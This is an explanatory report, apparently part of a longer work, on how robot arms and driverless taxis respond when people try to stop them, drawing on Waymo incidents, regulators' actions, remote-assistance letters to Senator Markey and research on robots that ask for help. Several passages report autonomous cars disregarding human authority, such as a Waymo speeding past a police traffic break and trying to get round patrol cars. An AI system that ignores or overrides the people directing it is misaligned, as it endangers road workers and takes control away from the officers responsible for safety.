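A model that does not start a task may still finish one that is under way. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary model begin a task and then switched to a version trained not to do it. Some of these versions never turned on a stove if they were in control from the start, but turned it on every time they took over midway. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle the arm was holding.

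To prevent both failures, Liu and colleagues changed the correct action throughout recordings of the forbidden task to keeping the arm still and leaving the gripper open or closed as it was. They trained the model on these and on unchanged recordings of other tasks. After a takeover midway or earlier, the original model completed the forbidden task in 99.7% of episodes and the retrained one in 1.3%, with no drops or falls. The retrained model still succeeded at 96.9% and 93.1% of permitted tasks on two LIBERO sets. A model trained without the unchanged recordings failed at every permitted task, presumably because it had learned to hold still whatever the instruction.

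The method forbids only tasks that the engineers chose in advance, so a bystander cannot forbid one by shouting. Nothing in the tests by Jang and colleagues suggests that an ordinary model would treat a shout as a reason to stop. Software outside the model would have to recognise the plea, switch control and choose the right way to stop. Liu and colleagues used their method only on tasks where a scripted hold had proved safe, such as carrying a bottle. If the arm were pressing someone's hand against the table, holding its position would keep the hand trapped.

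## Driverless cars told to stop by passengers and police

A driverless taxi gives people more ways to intervene than the robot arms in those tests did. Passengers can press buttons or call the company, and police officers can use sirens and flashing lights. Yet on two rides with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the car kept moving while people told it to stop. On one ride, it circled a car park while the passenger protested. On the other, it drove through a closed construction zone while the highway patrol, according to the passenger, shouted at it.

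### Eight circles in a car park

On 9 December 2024 Mike Johns, an artificial intelligence consultant from the Los Angeles area, was on his way to a flight from Phoenix, Arizona, when his Waymo began to circle a car park. Lake's *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* places this at a Hertz rental site, while Fox LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* places it at the airport. Johns first suspected a friend's prank. A support agent then told him through the car's speakers that she had received a notification of a possible "routing issue", so the car or the company's monitoring had apparently raised the alarm without a call from him.

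Johns told the agent that he was dizzy, had a flight to catch and couldn't get out. She replied that she could not control the car but was "trying to pull it over", and told him to use his app. Johns said later that the problem was "between you and the car, not my phone". The agent also seemed to dodge his question about whether Waymo would pay for a missed flight, and he began to suspect she was a bot.

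The car circled eight times. Johns estimated that the problem lasted five to seven minutes, and Waymo put his delay at just over five. The company said its support team stopped the circling, the car then took him to his destination, and a later software update fixed the fault. Neither Johns nor Waymo explained how the team did this when the agent had no control of the car, though a colleague may have sent it a new route. Escalation worked, since Johns soon reached a human, but handover took minutes because the agent could not control what the car did next.

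### What the "Pull over" button does

Johns may have had a quicker way to end the ride. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with California regulators in January, includes a passenger safety plan that describes a "Pull over" button on the in-car screen and in the app. A rider who presses it gets spoken and written confirmation that the car is looking for a safe place to stop, and can cancel the request. The software chooses the place by weighing safety, parking laws, likely congestion, free kerb space and the type of road.

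The 2026 plan dates from a year after Johns's ride, and neither news account mentions the "Pull over" button, so he may not have known about it. The agent may have been thinking of the button when she directed him to his app. If so, telling him to press "Pull over" on the screen would have been better. Under the plan, a safety video plays automatically only on a rider's first trip. Johns had already taken one short Waymo ride, so even under that plan he would have had to replay the video himself to see it again.

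The button sends a request to end the trip to the driving software, which then has to carry it out. This could still have worked for Johns if the software was failing to find a way out of the car park, because the car could have stopped beside a row of parked cars. The request might have failed if the software was unable to complete any new route.

### Through the cones on Highway 101

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding back to San Francisco in May 2026 when their Waymo came to a construction zone on Highway 101. Slade told ABC7 Los Angeles (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026) that the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones "and then sped up straight away". He says a highway patrol car chased them and someone shouted "Stop Waymo" three times. The Waymo eventually left the construction zone and took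 an exit into a residential neighbourhood. Slade told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that he had expected to die in the car.

The account of the shouting comes from Slade. ABC7 News' *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* quotes a 19 May post by an unnamed rider about a Waymo that "blasted through cones" and "sped away from the cops", but the rider may be Slade or his fiancée describing the same ride.

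In a recall filing quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), Waymo later told regulators that this kind of failure happened because its software did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, or both. A car that does not recognise the zone has a non-understanding, or a misunderstanding if it takes the closed lane for an open one. A car that recognises the cones but gives more weight to the danger of hitting a truck has understood the signal and overridden it, and better cone recognition would not fix that. Slade's description fits the second explanation slightly better, because the car had already tried to merge and the closed lane may have been the only gap left.

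Neither explanation accounts for how the car responded to the police. The news accounts do not mention whether the patrol car used its siren and lights, the signals a Waymo should obey. The car may even have taken the exit to pull over somewhere safe, and Slade, in the back seat, would have had trouble telling this from driving away from the police.

### The signals a Waymo should act on

The safety plan and an older Waymo help page describe how the cars and the company's staff should respond to various signals.

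| Signal | Who can give it | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| "Pull over" button | A rider | The car looks for a safe place to stop |
| Support button or urgent-help prompt | Anyone in the car | An agent speaks to the riders |
| Police siren and lights | Police | The car pulls over "as appropriate" |
| Approaching emergency vehicle | Emergency crews | The car yields |
| Emergency scene ahead | Emergency crews | The car steers away, turning round if necessary |
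| Unplanned road closure | Whoever closes the road | Staff can route the rest of the fleet elsewhere |
| Interference with the sensors | Anyone | The car stops or stays stopped, and support staff get an alert |

The plan's chapter on emergencies and other adverse events describes no response to a shout or a hand signal. The cars may still respond to gestures, since Waymo has separate protocols for dealing with police. But an officer or road worker who relied on the plan would have no reason to expect waving or yelling to work.

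A code on the window connects police officers to the company's hotline, staff can speak to them through the car's speakers, and trained agents can authorise an officer to switch the car to manual mode and drive it away. All of these require the officer to be standing next to the car. The siren and lights are the only options in the table for a car travelling at freeway speed.

Riders have less control than officers. Waymo tells riders not to touch the steering wheel or gear shift, and the software does not let them take over.

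### A recall, a fix and a ban

Slade's ride was part of a wider failure. On 18 May alone, seven Waymos drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, Freedom Bunker reports. Waymo paused freeway rides and in June recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 cars. The recall was a software update, and freeway service began to return in July.

The update did not solve the problem. In early November three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another Waymo disobeyed a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November (the date is from SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*), while highway patrol officers were holding back traffic so that workers could clear debris from the road. A widely viewed video shows the Waymo speeding past stopped cars and trying to get round the patrol cars, at one point with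 its turn signal on. Several officers had to block its path with their vehicles before it stayed behind them. The patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

The turn signal suggests that the software was planning to overtake. If so, it had detected the patrol cars but wrongly treated them as slow traffic. A traffic break is also harder to recognise than a closed lane, because officers signal it by how they drive. Training a car on thousands of pictures of cones would do little to help it recognise a traffic break.

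On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from all of the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public six days later and has no end date. Before they can return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company said the encounters on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, for the second time that year according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Its cars still carry passengers on surface streets.

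### The letter of 8 July

On 8 July 2026, between the recall and the ban, the US road safety agency NHTSA wrote to warn the driverless car industry about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate. A company could not rebut that criticism by saying its machine "behaved as designed", as DoorDash said of its robot in Chandler.

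NHTSA promised to meet the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, but the companies' proposals do not seem to have become public. On 30 July the agency announced a package of measures, described in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). It includes a public consultation on new guidance, covering emergency crews and remote assistance, and a three-year, $5 million partnership to develop a national performance standard. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, had already listed the guidance and the standards as work in progress, so they were not simply results of the meetings. Much of the package was also meant to speed up deployment, including permission for Waymo's rival Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year.

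The letter set no performance standard and named no company. A bill introduced by Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, would require every operator to run an emergency hotline that answers within 30 seconds, and to keep its cars out of an area within two minutes of an official notice. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards for how the cars must support emergency crews, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

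California's DMV adopted similar rules in April 2026. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and must direct their cars to leave or avoid a closed area within two minutes. Police can also cite the company for a car's traffic violations.

These limits suit a fire or a siege that lasts for hours, but a car at 65 miles per hour covers almost 900 metres in 30 seconds and about 3.5 kilometres in two minutes. Slade's Waymo could have been through the construction zone before anyone answered the phone, and an officer in pursuit has little time to make a call.

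### What the crash figures cover

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts Waymo's crash figures with the freeway ban. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over about 270 million miles. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

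Independent research supports the direction of this result. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered roughly 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The comparison is limited because Waymos drove mostly on slower city streets and the human average includes people who were drunk, tired or distracted.

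These findings are consistent with California's ban because they measure something different. Waymo's safety plan describes a comparison with human crash rates on surface streets, and the institute's study included no highways. Crash statistics also leave out failures to obey when nobody gets hurt. Johns's circles, Slade's ride and the November incursions on Highway 101 would all count as miles without a crash, as would any trip in which a car drove fast past road workers without hitting them.

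The crash reports also show that stopping too readily can be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymos' own mistakes almost always came from too much caution. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto Highway 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it safely. After more than two minutes, a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

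Slade's car might have caused a similar crash if it had stopped at the first shout. In a closed lane, the main danger would have been to workers and their equipment, and slowing to walking pace would probably have been safer than stopping abruptly or speeding up. When a police officer says "stop", it usually means "pull over when you safely can", so a car that stopped immediately would sometimes do harm.

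### Strangers who hold a car in place

In January 2026 a man trapped Doug Fulop and two other passengers in a Waymo in San Francisco. They were riding home when the man crossed in front of the car, turned back and began to scream at it. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. He was able to trap them because such cars stop when a person is close by, according to *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Star.

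Fulop called 911 and Waymo's support line. The company said that it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be safe with the doors locked. Bystanders eventually cheered the attacker, which distracted him. He moved away, and the car drove off after about six minutes. A police report supports Fulop's account. Waymo said that such events were rare and that its staff had stayed on the phone throughout.

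The dispute was over whether the car should move. The passengers and the company understood each other, and so did the passengers and the attacker. A taxi driver would probably have edged away, at some risk of injuring the man. Waymo's rule removes that risk but leaves the risk that he breaks a window and reaches the passengers. Fulop said he would avoid the service at night unless the company changed its policy.

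Other passengers have preferred a driverless car that stays locked and stationary to one with a human driver. Five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. He felt safe inside and thought a human driver might have panicked. The men left after about five minutes. KQED reported that in 2024 two men stood in front of a woman's Waymo in San Francisco and demanded her phone number. She felt like "a sitting duck", but still considered Waymo safer than a service with human drivers.

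California requires robotaxi companies to have safety plans that cover dangers including "hostile individuals", according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The commission approved Waymo's updated plan on 14 August 2026. The plan includes a horn that riders can sound and recorded warnings that the authorities are on their way, but it gives riders no way to order the car to leave. The commission did not judge how well the cars drive around police or roadworks, which is the DMV's job.

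### Whose command counts

Fulop's attacker made a Waymo stop more easily than the highway patrol did. He had no authority, but he was standing next to the car. The officers on Interstate 280 succeeded only when they took much the same approach and blocked the car's path with their vehicles. Anyone can stop a driverless car this way because the car does not need to interpret an obstruction. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco exploited a similar weakness by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, which then stayed still with their lights flashing, according to MPR News' *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023).

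If a car also obeyed any voice, strangers could abuse that too, and the risk could grow because people, unlike ordinary noise, change their behavior in response to the rule. The car should obey when the share of shouts that are genuine exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm of stopping for someone hostile and M is the harm of ignoring a genuine warning. With invented values of 20 for F and 99 for M, that threshold is about 17%. At first nearly all shouts would be genuine. But once people learned that a shout stops any robotaxi, pranksters and thieves would use it, and the genuine share might fall below the threshold.

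This objection is weaker than it looks on city streets, because anyone who wants to trap a Waymo there can already stand in front of it. Obeying shouts would give an attacker little extra power. It would mainly help people who cannot get in front of the car in time, such as a parent on the pavement who has seen a child run out. The objection is much stronger on a freeway, where nobody can safely stand in the road and a shout or recording from the next lane could stop a car in fast traffic.

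The danger also depends on the command. Slowing down for a stranger delays the trip by a few seconds. Opening the doors or driving to a new address at a stranger's request could amount to kidnapping, so those commands need proof of authority. Waymo's procedure for officers provides some, because an agent has to authorise manual mode before an officer can drive the car. Being inside the car gives passengers enough authority to ask it to pull over, but not to order it to drive at a man standing at the bumper.

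Uniforms, sirens and lights are quicker to check, but people can imitate them. California's electronic notices are harder to fake, and Sierra Daily News reports that a car already inside a restricted zone must leave it. But only local emergency officials can issue these notices. Road workers, who are among the people the DMV's ban is meant to protect, can't issue them and have no sirens, so they rely on cones, signs and hand signals.

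One remedy is to tell the cars about closures before they arrive. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 Los Angeles that highway agencies are feeding construction data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. That would give road crews an authenticated way to keep a car out, as long as someone updates the data when the cones move. It would not cover a traffic break like the one on Interstate 280, because officers can begin one with no planned closure to report.

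## The remote humans behind driverless taxis

The agent who could not stop Mike Johns's circling Waymo was working within a limit that most driverless car companies set on purpose. Remote assistants, as the industry calls them, may advise the car or speak to its passengers, but the software still controls the driving. Much of the public information about remote assistants comes from letters that seven companies wrote in early 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat.

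### From a question to an answer

The letters appear in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, from a company that runs driverless trucks. Waymo's letter gives the fullest account of how a car gets help:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question, sometimes even though its software could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free assistant who has qualified to handle that type of request.
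3. The assistant reviews the situation, then answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The assistant returns to the pool and waits for a question from any other car.

This takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually resolves the question itself before anyone answers. Waymo's assistants do not watch over particular cars, so they may miss a problem unless the car or a passenger reports it.

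Companies differ in what their remote assistants can see and hear. Zoox, which Amazon owns, shows its assistants the car's sensor data, including sound, and its planned actions. Motional's assistants get data only from the exterior cameras and sensors, with no picture or sound from the cabin, so an assistant guiding the car round an obstacle would not hear a passenger scream.

Passengers can also escalate to a human. Zoox riders have an "emergency call button" above their seats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, and Waymo riders can call from the in-car tablet. Sometimes the car alerts staff when the passenger has not called. In December 2025 a woman on her way to hospital gave birth in a Waymo in San Francisco. The car detected "unusual activity", and an assistant called to check on her and contacted 911.

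### Advising, talking and driving

The companies' letters differ most on what remote staff may do to the car itself.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they drive the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | No |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest a path, direct it to move or stop | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
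| Tesla | Advise, change the path or destination, nudge the car, unlock doors, reboot systems | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | No, but a few can prompt a stopped car to creep forward |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No |

Tesla's remote operators can talk with riders over a two-way audio link and, as a last resort, take direct control of the car. They can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped. Tesla argues that direct control lets an operator move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

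Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. The tool was designed for much the same danger that passengers faced on Wuhan's ring roads, but as of February 2026 Waymo had never used it outside training. Only the company's US-based Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and the police, could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

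Advice from a remote assistant is often enough to help a driverless taxi. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

### What the companies would not tell Markey

Markey's office published its findings in March 2026 as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes constantly and that companies measure it differently. Tesla and Waymo said the figures would reveal trade secrets. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, gave a different reason for the refusals, saying the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are" (quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven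 Remotely*).

Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software's ability, since the car makes many of them as a precaution and then resolves the situation alone. That is a fair objection to using the number to score autonomy. But a city that wants to know whether the company has enough staff for an emergency needs this number, including any precautionary requests that take up an assistant's time.

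The companies were more open about latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Average one-way figures ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility reported 100–140 milliseconds and Nuro 200. Motional's messages took 300 milliseconds from the car to the assistant and 80 on the way back. Waymo gave medians of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

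Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car covers 1.3 metres in that time, and the operator's command then has to travel back. When a remote assistant only advises the car, network delay matters much less than the time the assistant needs to look and decide. At 30 mph, a car covers 4 metres in 300 milliseconds but 67 metres in five seconds.

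Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. They need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, which Markey's office calls an unprecedented safety risk. Waymo replied that the assistants learn local road rules and that the most complex cases go to staff in the United States. The mistake that drew the most attention to Waymo's assistants happened at an American centre.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

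At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet give a probable cause.

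The car began with a non-understanding, which it handled well by stopping and asking. The remote assistant's answer turned that non-understanding into a misunderstanding. Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked an American licence or had seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The assistant worked at a centre in Michigan, where Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds, so neither seems likely.

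All the companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the path. That car's sensors supplied evidence against the advice, but a car that asks about a bus because it cannot read the signals has much less basis for rejecting the reply.

It can still take into account that assistants make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car puts the chance of active signals at 50% and that assistants get 2% of such questions wrong. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

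(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.02.

If passing a loading bus is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the decision rule from the first section sets the threshold at 1%, so the car should wait. A second "No" from another assistant would lower the chance that the bus is loading to about 0.04% if the two made their mistakes independently, but two people looking at the same unclear image might well make the same mistake. Waiting would have been simpler, since the bus was going to drive off.

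The safety board's account links a remote assistant's answer only to the case on 12 January, so better answers would not necessarily have prevented the other cases in Austin. The school district had counted 19 illegal passes by November 2025 and has issued at least 25 citations to Waymo since August of that year, according to The Austin Chronicle. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update, but the passes continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

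### One assistant for 43 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, including the Event Response Team, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for about 43 cars. The company was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 per assistant per hour. By June it had 3,871 cars, which would mean one assistant for about 55 cars if it had added no staff.

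Such a ratio can work as long as cars call at different times. Suppose N cars share c assistants, each answer takes s minutes, and a car drives for an average of Z minutes between questions. When all the assistants are busy, they give c / s answers a minute. Each car then needs one answer every Z + W minutes, where W is its average wait including the answer itself, so

W = N × s / c − Z.

In an example with 1,000 cars and 70 assistants, each answer takes half a minute (the number of cars and the answer time are invented). If each car drives for 10 minutes between questions, the assistants are busy about two-thirds of the time and a car waits little more than half a minute for an answer. With the same number of cars and assistants, the average wait rises to 2.1 minutes if every car asks after 5 minutes instead, and to 9.3 minutes if the questions also become harder and take a minute each.

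### The San Francisco blackout

On the evening of 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote human assistant that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many requested confirmation that a backlog built up.

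During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, according to company data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Other accounts describe this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car may have stopped several times. Stopped cars also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

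Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small. Asking takes a few seconds when an assistant is free, but in the blackout cars blocked junctions while they waited for an answer. In their letters to Markey, several companies say what a car does if its connection fails, which is usually to pull over. Aurora says its trucks will also pull over if an assistant fails to respond for any other reason. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that many of the Waymos in San Francisco had a working connection but got no answer, and waited in the road. A time limit on the wait could have made them pull over, or treat the junction as a four-way stop, before the queue grew.

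City dispatchers also had to wait when they phoned Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative had described a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles at a state regulator's conference in January.

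Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to park. Its roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 of them, and emergency crews moved two. At a city hearing in March, the company apologised for the communication failures. It can now tell all its cars about a regional outage, so that they can cross junctions with dead traffic lights without contacting remote staff. It also promised more hotline training and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. The outage message is probably the most useful change for another blackout, because the cars would send fewer requests and Waymo would need fewer people to answer them. It would help less in an earthquake or a flood, when the problems would differ from corner to corner.

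The company would not say how many staff it had added for such surges or how long its cars had blocked traffic. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said that having assistants in the Philippines "had no implications" for the outage. An extra tenth of a second of network delay is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes, which supports his claim.

### Police officers as a last resort

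Emergency crews may have to deal with a stopped car even without a backlog across the city. Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and wounded 15 others in central Austin. About eight minutes after the first 911 call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. A police officer got in and drove the car away, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026).

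A few streets away, four or five Waymos stood at a junction with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police used hand signals to direct them onwards for several minutes and several cycles of the traffic light. The Austin Chronicle reports that the cars did not move until the crews contacted remote assistance. City officials said the first blockage had not affected patients' care. A police lieutenant told councillors that driverless cars obey traffic lights more reliably than they obey officers.

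The officers had to explain their signals to somebody far away, who then had to relay them to the car. Each step took time that a human driver would not have needed. The officer who took the wheel got control immediately, but he could do that for only one car at a time.

### Passengers who do not wake up

A remote assistant has nothing to interpret when a passenger is asleep. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles on his way home from a birthday party. An assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers and finally called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

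A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger awake, but a remote assistant can only talk and look through the cabin camera. Company rules often require the assistant to call 911 if the passenger does not respond. Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, quoted in the Los Angeles Times. Officials in Austin said San Francisco had 250 in 2025. If the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital.

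If that share applies to all 99 calls, about three passengers needed hospital care and 96 did not. By the decision rule, calling is right when 0.03 is greater than F / (F + M), that is, when missing a patient is more than about 32 times as bad as a needless call. If the only harm of a needless call is waking a tired person and sending a crew for nothing, calling is easily justified, because a missed patient might die.

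But F also includes the harm to anyone else who needs that crew. Suppose a needless call sometimes delays help for another patient, and that this delay does as much harm as missing the sleeping one. Calling is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 3% of needless calls cause such a delay. Austin has not published how often this happens, and the rate probably varies with the time of night. The 3% who went to hospital are also an imperfect measure of who needed help. Some of them might have recovered without it, and crews may have treated other people on the spot.

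The benefit also depends on timing, because someone whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes. If an assistant spends most of an hour trying to wake a passenger before calling 911, the city still sends a crew, but it arrives too late for such a patient. A shorter wait would save more of the people who are ill, though crews would also wake more passengers who are only asleep.

Better information would help with both problems. Suppose a sensor could confirm normal breathing in 60 of the 96 healthy sleepers without wrongly clearing any of the three patients. Austin would then answer 39 calls as possible heart attacks, and about 8% of them would be real. The other 60 passengers might need only a knock on the window. Robotaxi companies already pay nearby gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open, and could pay someone to knock. But normal breathing does not rule out every emergency,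 so whoever knocks would need to know when to call an ambulance.

### Who pays for a needless call

Patterson told Austin's city council in April 2026 that the calls are "very resource-heavy" and that most of the passengers need no further treatment. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, argues that companies have less reason to solve a problem when somebody else takes responsibility. He says local governments are "massively subsidizing" driverless cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, similarly complained that stalled cars turn emergency crews into "default roadside assistance".

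A Waymo spokesperson replied that the company has "robust systems and trained professionals" to support riders. David Margines, a product director there, said its cars can be safer in a medical emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know what to do. Kasendar broadly agreed, and the episode made him more likely to use Waymo. He paid only the original $8 fare.

Both sides can be right, because they count different losses. A passenger benefits from a cautious policy, and a company that calls 911 avoids blame for a death. If the city pays for the crew, F is close to zero for the company, so calling looks right at almost any probability that the passenger needs help. Charging the company the real cost of each needless call would align its calculation with the city's. A much higher fee could make assistants hesitate to call for the three passengers who need an ambulance.

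### Rules and bills

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide the 30-second hotline described in the previous section. The 53-minute wait in December was more than 100 times the 30-second limit. The rule should reduce such waits, but Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief in San Francisco's fire department, said that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car even after his crews get through to them.

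San Francisco leaders backed Kevin Mullin's federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, when he presented it in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). It would require a hotline and standardise how companies respond to fires, crashes and road closures, according to Maxwell's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (2026). Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, wants something like this because his crews have about four minutes to respond and no time to look up how each company's car works.

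Austin has fewer options. A 2017 Texas law stops cities from making their own rules for driverless cars. A 2025 law requires companies to get the state's permission to run a commercial service, and the state can suspend or withdraw that permission. The proposed federal SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require more safety data from companies, but parts of it could restrict states and cities further.

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. He also promised a bill with standards for where assistants work, how they qualify, how long messages may take and what companies must report. His office's outline does not mention how many assistants a company must have for its cars.

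## Robots that estimate whether they have understood

The Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin sent a question to a remote assistant because its software could not resolve the situation alone. Many robot control models do not check whether they have understood, and will move even when the instruction is gibberish. Researchers have built two kinds of software that could add such a check. In a 2023 design, a robot asks a person when more than one reading of an instruction remains plausible. In a 2018 design, a robot arm estimates whether any goal it knows can explain a person's push. If none can, it learns less from the push but may carry on without asking.

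### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, a program for robots that plan with a large language model. In their main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo works in five steps:

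1. The language model reads the instruction and a list of the objects in view, then writes four possible next actions. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is correct. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that action's score.
3. KnowNo discards every action that scores below a fixed threshold.
4. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out.
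5. Otherwise the robot asks a person, who picks one of the remaining actions or halts the robot if none is right.

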